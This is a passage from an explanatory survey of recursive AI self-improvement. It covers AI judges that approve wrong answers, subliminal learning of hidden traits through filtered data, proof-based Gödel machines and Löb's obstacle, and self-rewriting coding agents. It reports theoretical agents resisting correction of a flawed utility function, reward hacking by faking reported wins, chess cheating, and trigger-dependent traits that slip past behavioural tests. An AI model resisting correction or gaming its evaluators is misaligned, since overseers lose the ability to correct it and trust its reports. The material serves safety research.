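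Selection can have the same effect without any training. Zhou had a small Qwen model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and select the one it rated highest. The model's approval exceeded the true pass rate by 20 points for a single program and by 59 points for the selected program, although the selected programs passed their tests barely more often than single ones.

### Do AI judges favour their own output?

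A judge might also prefer an answer because a similar model wrote it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, list this "self-enhancement" bias among the known faults of AI judges, along with a preference for long answers and sensitivity to the order of the answers. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, had to correct AI reviewers that were more lenient with AI-written scientific papers than with human-written ones.

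*Jagged Judges* (2026) reports a related effect in persuasion. When one model argued against a judge's verdict, Claude Opus changed the verdict more often if the judge was also Claude Opus than if it was another model, by 15 to 57 percentage points in most conditions. This doesn't directly measure whether Claude Opus prefers its own writing, and part of the difference may arise because it is easier to persuade in general.

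In a self-rewarding loop, all the competing answers come from the same model, so self-preference that raises every score equally doesn't change which answers are selected. It does harm when the judge compares its own model's answers with those of other models, or when it favours a style that some answers have more of. Zhou's results suggest that belonging to the same model family isn't the main problem. After self-play, Qwen3-4B accepted 91% of its own wrong answers, and a larger Qwen model accepted 77% of them. Meta's Llama accepted 57%, but Gemma, which is also from a different family, accepted 92%.

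### What the defences need

People often defend self-grading by saying that checking an answer can be easier than producing it, which only helps if the judge actually checks. Zhou's judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers when told to recompute the answer. It accepted 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing, even though it could see the answer being graded throughout. In a stricter version used as a training reward, the judge solved the problem without seeing the answer being graded, and it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

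This method works only if the judge can solve the problem, its mistakes differ from those of the model it judges, and there is a final answer to compare. Qwen3-4B could solve 93% of these problems when it reasoned. In the coding experiment, committing to an answer first made the smallest judge worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong. Since the judge must already know how to solve the problem, the method mainly prevents false progress, and accuracy in Zhou's experiment stayed flat.

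Another defence, used in Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022), is to give the judge written principles, so that people set the criteria once and a model applies them to any number of answers. Yuan and colleagues write that a language model gives feedback on answers and refines them, then a separate reward model is trained on the resulting data and stays fixed while the chatbot learns from its scores. They cite a comparison in which such AI feedback worked about as well as human feedback.

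The principles have to mention what people care about, and the judge has to apply them as people would. Yuan and colleagues used a scoring guide that gives points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, but none specifically for being true. The same model agreed with human raters on 65.1% of pairs when using this guide, but on only 26.6% when using another five-point guide with different wording. A developer therefore needs human ratings to check whether a judge is following its instructions.

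A judge that is separate from the model, or frozen, can't change with it, but the model can still learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. When Zhou kept the original judge unchanged, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 65% to 89%, because the answers had become more convincing. Training against a Llama judge left a gap of 40 percentage points between the judge's approval rate and the model's accuracy. Requiring approval from judges of three different model families didn't help either. The share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73% during training.

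Freezing worked better for Shafayat and colleagues, who had the original model vote once on every problem and used the majority answers as a permanent answer key. Training was much more stable than with constantly updated votes, and performance was comparable. Training was probably more stable because a fixed key accepts only one answer per problem, so the model can't be rewarded for a new mistake. But any errors in the original majority answers remain in the key throughout training.

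Hearing someone argue the other side may also help the judge. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), two copies of a model debated before a judge, and training them to win made the judge more accurate. This depends on an opponent that can find the mistake in an argument and a judge that can follow the explanation.

The simplest safeguard is to bring back a small outside evaluator. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of the DAPO problems, about 174, and used their true answers only to decide when to stop training. This preserved nearly all of the gain on the other tests as well, because accuracy peaked at about the same step on all of them. A developer using this method needs some questions whose answers don't come from the model, and those questions must be similar enough to the rest that accuracy on both starts to fall at the same time.

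## Traits that pass from one model to another through filtered data

A filter can reject every bad item and still not control what the next model learns, because training data can carry a trait that no single item shows. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in *Subliminal Learning*, a July 2025 preprint that *Nature* published in peer-reviewed form in April 2026. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait of a teacher model by training on the teacher's output, even though that output is unrelated to the trait.

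### The owl experiment

The basic experiment has five steps:

1. The researchers instruct a model that it loves owls. This model is the teacher.
2. They ask the teacher to continue short lists of numbers.
3. They discard every response that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. They train the student on the rest. The student is a fresh copy of the same model and never sees the instruction about owls.
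5. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

When GPT-4.1 was both teacher and student, a student trained on the teacher's numbers named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). The rate was 12% for a control student whose teacher had no favourite. Traits also passed through code and written-out reasoning. Cloud and colleagues then tested a misaligned teacher, one trained to give harmful responses, and its student became misaligned even though they had removed numbers with negative associations from the teacher's output. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the student proposed eliminating humanity, according to Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*.

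Other researchers have reproduced the effect, though not in every model or for every trait. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, had each teacher write 30,000 number lists, filtered them, and trained students on 10,000. One student of Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control student. Chess moves also transmitted traits, but less well. Ministral 8B showed almost no effect with any trait. Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favoured those animals.

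The same team trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's lists from a neutral teacher's. Given one list of each kind, it would identify the panda-loving teacher's about 53% of the time, barely better than chance. A more powerful classifier might do better, but a person reading the lists one by one would see almost nothing to tell them apart.

### Why matching numbers can change a preference

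Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this result. Suppose the teacher and student start with identical parameters, and the teacher takes one small training step towards liking owls. Because the teacher uses the same parameters for all its tasks, this step also slightly changes the numbers it writes. If the student then takes a small step towards matching those numbers, its step cannot point away from the teacher's step.

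Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate the argument in symbols. Let Δθ be the teacher's change in parameters, and let J be the table of how much each output on the unrelated task changes when each parameter changes. The teacher's outputs then shift by JΔθ. A student that learns at rate η to match them takes the step

**δθ = η·JᵀJΔθ**

Multiplying the two steps together shows whether they point the same way:

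**Δθ · δθ = η·‖JΔθ‖² ≥ 0**

The right-hand side is a squared length, so it can't be negative. It is zero only if the teacher's change doesn't alter its outputs on the unrelated task. If the teacher's step reduced some measure of error, such as how rarely it names owls, the student's small step reduces the same error or leaves it unchanged. The formula holds whatever the data are about.

A model with two parameters, u and v, illustrates this. Suppose its preference for owls is u and the number it outputs is u + v. Raising the teacher's u by 1 also raises its number by 1. A student with the same base model is trained only on that number, and training raises its u and v by 0.5 each. Its number now matches the teacher's, and its preference for owls has risen half as much. A student built on a different base model may also output u + v, but its preference for owls might be u − v. The same training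 step would then match the number and leave the preference unchanged.

The theorem covers only the first small step, whereas real training takes thousands. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, followed the whole training process in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They gave the network three extra outputs that had no meaning, trained a teacher on digits, and trained a student only to match those outputs from the teacher on images of random noise. The student then recognised 55% of digits without having trained on any, compared with 10% for guessing.

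At 78% of the steps, the update that matched the extra outputs also pointed slightly towards better digit recognition. The overlap was tiny, with an average cosine of 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Yet it produced the whole effect, because when Kitkana and Arora removed only that overlap from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the extra outputs as well as before.

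Zhang and Chen found that transfer first grew as the teacher moved away from the shared starting point, then weakened because the theorem's approximation no longer held.

### What the student learns

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives the most developed explanation for language models. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers added to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in some direction. Blank and colleagues found that an instruction to love an animal works much like adding such a vector, and that training the student on numbers the teacher wrote gives it a similar vector. When they cancelled the vector inside the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost nothing passed to the student.

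This explains some of the failures. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs didn't change the original model's stated preferences, and no student acquired a preference for any of these animals.

A steering vector probably doesn't fully explain how traits pass through filtered data, because skills can pass too. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to count letters and had it answer 11,000 ordinary requests, none about letters or spelling. A student model trained on those answers improved at letter counting from 27% to 60%. The best steering vector they found reached only 49%.

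### Attempts to stop the transfer

Changing the base model is the best-supported remedy. Dubiński and colleagues recount that in the original experiments, a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Blank and colleagues argue that this is because different models represent the same concept by different internal directions, so a trace left by one model does not correspond to the same concept in another.

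However, traits can sometimes pass between different base models. In a variant called phantom transfer, a teacher with a preference for, say, the United Kingdom answers everyday requests. A set of rules and an AI judge that knows the preference remove every answer that hints at it, yet the preference can still reach students built on other models. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) describe later findings that the filtered answers keep faint traces of the preference, which readers can often spot, so this transfer may simply result from imperfect filtering. But they also found weak transfer between different base models with subliminal learning itself, so using a different base model for the student reduces the risk without removing it.

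Paraphrasing the data helps only if a model unrelated to the teacher does it. Blank and colleagues found the same mechanism when the teacher's task was to paraphrase text, so having the teacher reword its own data may leave the trace in place or add a new one. An unrelated model's rewrite should remove patterns specific to the teacher, but it may add its own.

In the theory, mixing in clean data dilutes the trait. In the two-parameter example, if half the training data came from an unbiased copy of the original model, the student would end up raising its number by 0.5 instead of 1, and its liking for owls would still rise, but by 0.25 instead of 0.5.

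Researchers disagree most sharply over the choice of training method. Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on. The rank sets how many independent directions of change the add-on allows. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer peaked at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all the parameters. They concluded that transfer is a fragile by-product of LoRA.

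Feng, Springer and colleagues repeated the comparison but tuned the learning rate separately for each rank. The peak disappeared, and transfer got stronger as rank decreased. After training on about 25,800 number lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. Penalties that discourage large changes to the model also strengthened transfer, as did more data. Students with all their weights trained could pick up the preference too, but they needed orders of magnitude more data than rank-2 LoRA students.

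Calling this transfer an artifact therefore seems too dismissive. A developer who trains all of a model's parameters on a modest dataset probably faces little risk from it, but developers who use synthetic data often use a lot of it.

### Selecting data and selecting models

The filter selects perfectly among items, reducing the share that mention owls to zero. But the trait that matters is how often the trained model names owls. In the Price equation for models, the selection term is zero because the original model has only one descendant, so nobody chooses between models. If the original names owls about as often as the control student, the trait rises from 12% to over 60%, entirely through transmission change.

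If this kind of filter can't detect the trace, making it stricter wouldn't help, just as it wouldn't help with errors that a verifier always accepts. Nief and colleagues cite a finding that the effect disappears when training ignores the few positions where differently biased teachers would write different numbers. But to find those positions, someone must already know which biases to compare. Kitkana and Arora's method has the same limitation, because they needed correctly labelled digits to know which part of each step to remove. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports a method that finds and prevents the transfer without harming performance on the task, though it requires datasets with hidden traits from a variety of tasks.

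A model that filters training data can pass on a trait through the examples it selects. Feng, Springer and colleagues describe logit-linear selection, which starts with an existing collection of answer pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. A model scores each pair by how much a biased instruction, such as one to love owls, raises the probability it assigns to the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. A student model trained on the highest-scoring pairs can acquire the bias, even though no biased model wrote any of the text. An AI filter with a bias its developers don't know about might accidentally produce a weaker version of this effect.

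An AI judge can pass a hidden trait to a student model through scores alone. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student trained only on its own outputs, each scored once by an AI judge, still acquired the judge's hidden trait. Transfer stopped when the experimenters removed the difference in reward between judges with and without the trait.

### Testing the student

An evaluator does not have to rely on the filter. It can test the student and discard it if it has the trait, so that selection acts on the model itself. This works well for a preference for owls, since asking about favourite animals a few hundred times would expose most of the affected students. Comparing the student's answers with those of a control student trained on a neutral teacher's data makes the test more reliable.

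Whether a test detects an inherited trait can depend on how the question is worded. Feng, Springer and colleagues found that many student models answered "Qwen" when asked to name their favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's favourite animal in stories and other everyday answers.

The rest of the prompt can matter even more. Nief and colleagues trained a student model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, with an opening instruction that told the student it was ChatGPT. When tested with the same instruction, the student mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers about favourite animals. That fell to 13% with no instruction and 0.9% with an instruction that it was Qwen, so a tester who used the Qwen instruction would have passed the model.

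Dubiński and colleagues produced a trait that depends on a trigger. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, then trained a student on the teacher's number lists. The student answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with female names and to none with male names. Suppose an evaluator sends the student 1,000 varied prompts, five of which contain a female name. The chance that all five answers are in English is 0.765⁵, or about 26%, and the evaluator could easily mistake a single French answer for a glitch.

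In another of their experiments, the teacher cheated at chess by tampering with the game. Its student, trained on numbers, tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model and at most 7% for control students. No question about preferences would have revealed this. (In both experiments the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which contain more information than the text alone, and it remained well short of the teacher.)

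Testers may also look for the wrong trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measured transfer among 30 favourite colours and found that a teacher model's preference for one colour sometimes strengthened the student model's preference for a different colour more than its preference for the same one.

A behavioural test can therefore reject a student for a trait if somebody thought to look for it and the test conditions bring it out. But if every student trained on the same data has the trait, choosing among them won't remove it, and the developer has to change the teacher, the data or the base model.

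An evaluator may learn more by inspecting the student model itself. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) introduces a "weight lens" that reads a hidden trait from the parameters of a single trained model. The lens identified the trait of nearly every student, including traits that never appeared in the images generated with that student's help. These traits, such as favourite animals, were planted deliberately, so it is still unclear how useful the lens would be for detecting a subtle form of misalignment.

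Records of where data came from offer another way to find problems. In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) class subliminal learning as a form of inheritance and call for tracing which models contributed to which descendants and testing the descendants independently. They note that the same fault in several descendants doesn't prove that one model passed it on, since the fault may have some other shared cause. With good records, a developer who finds a fault in a teacher can at least identify every model trained on its output and test those models for it.

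## Programs that approve their successors by proof

A developer who finds a hidden trait in a trained model can still refuse to release it. Theorists have also studied programs that decide whether their own replacements run, so nobody outside can refuse. Each program has only one successor, so every change is a transmission change. The result depends on the goal people gave the first program and on how reliably each program judges the next.

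### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. It has two parts at the start. One deals with the outside world and can use any ordinary learning method, while the other searches for proofs. The proofs start from axioms that people write in advance, which cover:

- how the hardware carries out each instruction, and what the program's initial code is
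- what people know about the environment, including probabilities
- which inputs count as reward, and what computation costs
- the utility function u, which is typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life

The proof searcher produces candidate rewrites together with proofs about them. A rewrite runs only if its proof ends in what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

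**u(run this rewrite now) > u(keep the present program and go on searching)**

The right-hand side includes the value of any better rewrite that the search might still find. If waiting would have a higher value, the theorem is false and a sound proof searcher can't prove it. Schmidhuber concludes that the machine never makes a small improvement at the expense of a larger one. The left-hand side includes all the changes that the new program will later make, so a single proof has to cover all of its successors.

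Schmidhuber uses proofs because testing a behavior may take the machine's entire lifetime. In his earlier success-story algorithm, a program changed itself and later undid any changes that had not been followed by faster reward. The Gödel machine has to predict results instead of measuring them.

Finding the proofs could take impossibly long. The initial searcher tries out proof-writing programs and gives longer ones less time. If their language has two instructions, each additional instruction halves a program's share of the time. A useful program of 100 instructions would then take about 2^100, or 10^30, times as long to find and run as to run alone. The machine may speed up its own searcher, but it needs a proof for that too. It must also ignore every improvement it can't prove. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a later coding agent, replaces the proofs with tests.

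People apply their judgement to the design once, when they choose the utility function and the other axioms. They may still send reward signals afterwards. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, total reward rises by 3 whenever a certain input is "11", and a person could be sending that input. But the signal only adds to the total that the machine maximises, and doesn't let the person veto a rewrite. The machine can replace its utility function only if it proves that the replacement is better according to the present one. Schmidhuber argues that it therefore can't switch to a bogus function that gives large rewards for nothing.

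His optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms can still be false. Suppose people wrongly include an axiom that a pump can't overheat. The machine may then prove that running the pump at full speed is best, and replace itself with a program that does so. The proof is valid, and the procedure doesn't require anyone to check the axiom against the pump.

### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

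Even with true axioms, a program has trouble proving that it can trust a successor. According to *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed in 2013 that a purely logical agent can trust another agent's reasoning only if the other agent uses a strictly weaker system. Trusting here means proving that the other agent's conclusions will be true.

The difficulty comes from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. Let T be a formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and let □P stand for "T can prove P". Löb's theorem is:

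**If T proves (□P → P), then T proves P**

By Löb's theorem, T can prove □P → P, the statement that P is true if T can prove it, only when T can also prove P. If P is a falsehood such as 0 = 1, then □P → P amounts to the claim that T is consistent. T can therefore prove its own consistency only if it can also prove that 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Suppose program A wants to hand over to program B, and both reason in T:

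1. A will run B only if A can prove in T that everything B does will be safe.
2. B will take an action only if B can prove in T that the action is safe.
3. A can't check B's actions one by one, because they depend on future events and B may be better than A at finding good ones. A therefore needs a general principle: for any action, if T proves that it is safe, then it is safe.
4. One possible action is to disconnect a smoke alarm. For this action, the principle has the form □P → P, where P is "disconnecting the alarm is safe". By Löb's theorem, if T proves this, T also proves that disconnecting the alarm is safe.
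5. The same holds for every other action. If T proves the general principle, it proves that every action is safe, and B's check in step 2 no longer excludes anything.

A useful T therefore can't prove the principle, so A can't approve B in this way, even if B is safe and A is an earlier version of the same program. The obstacle also arises when a program reasons about what it will do tomorrow.

Some rewrites avoid the problem. Schmidhuber's example is making a subroutine of the proof searcher twice as fast, which may be easy to justify without working out everything the machine will do later. The problem matters more when the successor will make different decisions than its predecessor would have, which is usually the reason for building a more capable successor.

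### Ways around the obstacle

The simplest solution is for each successor to use a weaker formal system. *a simple model of the loebstacle* describes a descending chain in which every system can prove the next one consistent. Such a chain eventually ends. If the first program's system is ten levels above the weakest usable one, the lineage can make ten handovers, and the last program can't approve a successor. Each program also has a weaker logic than its predecessor, although self-improvement is meant to make successors stronger.

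*Vingean Reflection*, a January 2015 Machine Intelligence Research Institute report by Fallenstein and Soares, treats this as part of the larger problem of how a program can reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent. The name refers to the writer Vernor Vinge, who argued that people can't predict in detail what something smarter than them will do.

One proposal, Marcello's waterfall, lets the chain of successors go on forever, but then the agent may put off its goal forever. Suppose a program has to press a button once, on any day it likes. Today's version proves that tomorrow's version will make sure the button gets pressed, so it waits. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, and no version ever presses the button. Researchers call this the procrastination paradox.

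According to the forum post *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, two other proposals avoid both Löb's obstacle and the paradox. One is a modified waterfall. The other, parametric polymorphism, adds an unspecified number to the system, and each version accepts its successor's conclusions with that number reduced by one. No version needs to know the number, so all can follow the same rules. Neither proposal fully settles the problem, according to the post, partly because an agent may still be unable to trust its own reasoning in a natural way.

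Another approach is to assume more mathematics. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) built a principle of the form "if this is provable, then it is true" into HOL4, a program for checking proofs. They had to assume that an extremely large infinite set exists, which the original system can't prove. Extending the method to programs that replace themselves requires an infinite hierarchy of such assumptions. Mathematicians have long studied assumptions like these, but here people have to accept them in advance for every later version.

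An agent can also give up certainty. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They sketch basic results on when agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties over time. This may be the most promising approach for AI, since no realistic system can be certain about the world, but the results are still preliminary.

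Researchers disagree about how much Löb's obstacle matters in practice. Engineers routinely prove useful facts about particular programs, even though no method can settle every question about every program. A developer can also use a small proof checker that the AI model cannot modify. The model proposes a change with a proof that the change preserves some stated property, and the checker accepts or rejects the proof. No version of the model has to prove that the checker is reliable, because people have already decided to rely on it.

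Such a checker is an outside evaluator, though only for properties that somebody has written down. The Gödel machine has no such evaluator, since it may rewrite its own checker. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) warns that changing how a system improves itself may invalidate earlier verification results. That risk is a good reason to keep the checker fixed.

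### Whose goals judge a change of goals?

A program that could predict its successors perfectly might still not keep its original goal. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) found that whether it does depends on how it calculates the value of a change.

In their model, every action has two parts. One affects the world, and the other sets the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) or its utility function for the next step. Each step earns a utility between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ reduces the weight of later steps. The agent picks the action with the highest expected total:

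**Value at step t = E[uₜ + γ·uₜ₊₁ + γ²·uₜ₊₂ + …]**

(In this formula, uₜ is simply the utility earned at step t.) Everitt and colleagues define three agents, which differ in the utility function they use to score future steps and in the policy they expect to be acting then:

- **A hedonistic agent** scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then.
- **An ignorant agent** scores future steps with its present utility function, but assumes that its present policy will still be choosing the actions.
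- **A realistic agent** also uses its present utility function, but takes into account that the changed policy will be choosing the actions.

Their example is a chess program whose reward depends on playing legal moves and winning. Because of a bug, the program can type a command that changes its utility function to a constant 1, whatever happens on the board. Suppose γ is 0.9, so that the most it can earn in total is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. It expects to average 0.5 per step if it goes on playing properly and 0.05 if it stops caring about chess. Counting from the step after the change, the three agents compare these totals:

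| Agent | Value of playing on | Value of changing the utility function |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 0.5 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change. The ignorant agent is indifferent and may make it by accident. The realistic agent refuses, because its present utility function rewards winning games, and a successor that gets full marks for any move will win fewer of them.

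Everitt and colleagues prove this in general for realistic agents that start with an optimal policy. In every situation the agent reaches, each later policy scores exactly as well on the original utility function as the first policy would have. Choosing a worse successor is itself a lower-value action, so an optimal agent doesn't choose one. Its successor is therefore optimal too, and the same argument applies to each successor after that. The theorem allows rewrites that don't affect utility.

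*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had reached a similar conclusion for agents that change themselves only when they strictly gain from it. Everitt and colleagues show that the conclusion holds even when the agent breaks ties arbitrarily.

### A first utility function that is wrong

The theorem guarantees performance as measured by the agent's first utility function, which may differ from what people want. In measuring performance, Everitt and colleagues assume that the two are the same. If the designers made a mistake in that function and want to correct it, a realistic agent will resist, because the corrected successor would score lower by the uncorrected function. For the same reason, an agent designed to learn its goals gradually may modify itself to stop learning.

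The guarantee also doesn't stop the agent from hacking its reward while keeping the same goal. The realistic chess program won't change its utility function, but Everitt and colleagues note that it might alter the chess software to report wins that never happened. If its utility function simply counts reported reward, this is a good plan, and a realistic agent will make sure its successors keep following it.

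Anything the utility function leaves out is unprotected. Suppose the chess program also explains its moves to a student, but its utility function rewards only winning. A rewrite that removes the explanations leaves the number of wins unchanged, so the agent may accept it. If the explanations use computing time that could be spent finding better moves, the agent has a reason to remove them. Schmidhuber also considers a looser target theorem, which allows any rewrite that provably doesn't lower utility and so would also allow the agent to remove the explanations.

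The first criterion can therefore survive unchanged throughout a lineage, along with every mistake in it. An outside evaluator who finds that the student has stopped learning can change the criterion or return to an older version. In these models, any such correction must first pass a test applied by the function that needs correcting.

### Small errors in choosing a successor

Real programs don't choose perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, extend the model to agents that accept a plan whose expected value is up to ε below the best available. They prove that the expected loss at step t, compared with the original policy in the same situation, can be as large as

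**min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ))**

This is an upper limit, but Tětek and colleagues construct a case that comes within a factor of γ of it. If γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.1, the agent's initial error is at most 1% of the maximum total of 10. The limit then grows as follows:

| Step | Largest expected loss (out of 10) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.74 |
| 30 | 2.1 |
| 40 | 6.1 |
| 45 | 10 |

The cause is discounting. A successor might do everything right for 44 steps and earn nothing from the 45th onwards. At step 45 it loses the full 10, but at the start this loss counts as only 10 × 0.9^44, or about 0.097. Because this is less than 0.1, the agent may approve the successor. An agent that can't rewrite itself would choose again at step 45 and still come within 0.1 of the best option. Weaker discounting delays the problem. With γ at 0.99 and the same 1% initial error, the limit reaches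 the maximum at step 460.

A rare failure can slip through in a similar way. Suppose a successor fails permanently after a signal that has a 1% chance of appearing at the first step. The failure costs 9, but the expected loss is only 0.09, which again falls within the tolerance. (The paper's version of this example attaches the failure to the common signal. This must be a slip, since the expected loss would then be far larger than ε.)

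Tětek and colleagues contrast this with agents that choose perfectly but have slightly wrong knowledge. If the utility function is off by at most ε per step, the loss is at most

**2ε/(1 − γ)**

With ε at 0.01 and γ at 0.9, this limit is 0.2 out of 10 at every step. The limits for errors in beliefs about the world or in the discount factor don't grow either. The agent never approves a successor that is worse by its own slightly mistaken standard, so the original error passes down unchanged.

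A lineage with a slightly wrong goal can do better in the long run than one that has the right goal but makes small mistakes in its choices. But the small limit applies only if the goal is nearly right in every situation. If ε is 0.5, half the range of utility, the limit is the full 10 from the start.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent will deteriorate this much. They assume that the agent can make any change to itself at any time, and that nobody outside can correct it. They see their results as a reason to do more research on corrigibility, meaning designs that let people correct a system's goals, knowledge or behaviour. A person watching the successor in the example would see nothing wrong for 44 steps, but could limit the damage by restoring the old version soon after the 45th.

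## Coding agents that rewrite themselves and are ranked by a fixed test

The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own program and keeps every version that still works, so it can go back to earlier ones. It runs each rewritten program on a fixed set of programming problems and records the score. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) chose tests over proofs because nobody can prove in practice that a realistic change to an AI system will help. For example, a tool for running tests may help one coding agent and confuse another, and the way to find out is to try it.

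### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A coding agent consists of a language model and a program around it, which supplies instructions and tools and determines what happens to the model's answers. The Darwin Gödel Machine changes only the surrounding program. It starts with one simple agent that can run commands and edit files, and then repeats five steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
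2. A language model reads the logs of the parent's attempts at the test problems and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent treats the proposal as an ordinary programming task and carries it out on a copy of its own code, which produces the child.
4. The child attempts ten test problems. If it can still edit code, it goes on to a larger set, and the strongest agents get more problems for a more accurate score.
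5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if its score is low.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has. In a simplified version of the formula, an agent's weight is its score divided by one plus its number of working children. An agent that solves 50% of the problems and has four such children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves 20% and has none gets 0.20, so the weaker agent is twice as likely to be the next parent. As a result, a change that lowers the score at first still has a chance to lead to later improvements. In one run, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents.

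The agents can't change the test problems, the language models, or the rules for choosing parents and keeping children. The test is therefore an outside evaluator. People also control the copying, so the arrangement is close to the breeder scenario.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues used two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of real problems from open-source Python projects, and Polyglot has smaller exercises in several programming languages. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench and from 14% to 38% on 50 Polyglot tasks. These results are dated, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote all the code changes and much stronger models have appeared since.

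On the full Polyglot benchmark, the best agent solved 30.7% of the tasks, compared with 14.2% for the first agent. This gain was about a third smaller than the gain on only the tasks used for selection. Some drop is normal, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck.

To find out which parts of the system mattered, the team removed or changed them one at a time:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
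|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any rewriting | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent writes every rewrite | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive: the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

In the version without an archive, scores did not affect which agent became the next parent. The only selection was for agents that still worked, and rewriting achieved almost nothing. This is fairly direct evidence that the gains depended on choosing among rewrites, although removing the archive also made it impossible to return to an earlier agent.

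Selection had many broken agents to remove. Even in the full system, only 51.3% of the new agents on SWE-bench could still edit code. When the first agent wrote every rewrite, only 32.5% could. Improved agents were therefore probably better at producing working successors, as well as at solving the test problems. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so differences of ten points are unlikely to be noise.

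The improvements included finer control over file editing and a routine that makes several attempts and has a model pick the best. Some of them carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent that evolved on SWE-bench solved 59.5% of 200 tasks there, compared with 19.0% for the first agent. But the agent that evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini hardly helped other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it raised the Polyglot score only from 35.6% to 36.8%. Zhang, Hu and colleagues take both results as evidence that the improvements generalise, though the second seems to be weak evidence. They also report that one agent's score rose although the underlying fault remained.

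### Choosing parents by their descendants

An agent that programs well may still be bad at improving its own code. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, therefore choose parents by estimating how well their descendants perform. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes this measure, clade-level metaproductivity, as the combined performance of an agent and all its descendants, which together form its clade.

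Suppose agent A solves 40% of the problems but its descendants average 30%, while agent B solves 30% and its descendants average 45%. The Darwin Gödel Machine would favour A if both had the same number of children. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour B, much as cattle breeders judge a bull by its daughters' milk. In terms of the Price equation, descendants' scores include the transmission change, which an agent's own score omits.

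The Huxley-Gödel Machine did better than earlier self-improving coding agents on two coding benchmarks while using less computing time. It judges an agent by how well its descendants perform. Under certain assumptions, a program that knew the exact value of this measure could simulate the original, proof-based Gödel machine, but the real system only estimates it. Because the descendants' scores come from the same benchmarks, a line of agents that gets better at exploiting a benchmark's flaw would also look productive.

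### Letting agents rewrite the way they improve

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people designed the procedure that turns test logs into a proposal for a new feature, and the agents can't change it. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that procedure part of the code that agents may rewrite. Each agent has one part that solves tasks and another that modifies agents, and the second part can modify itself.

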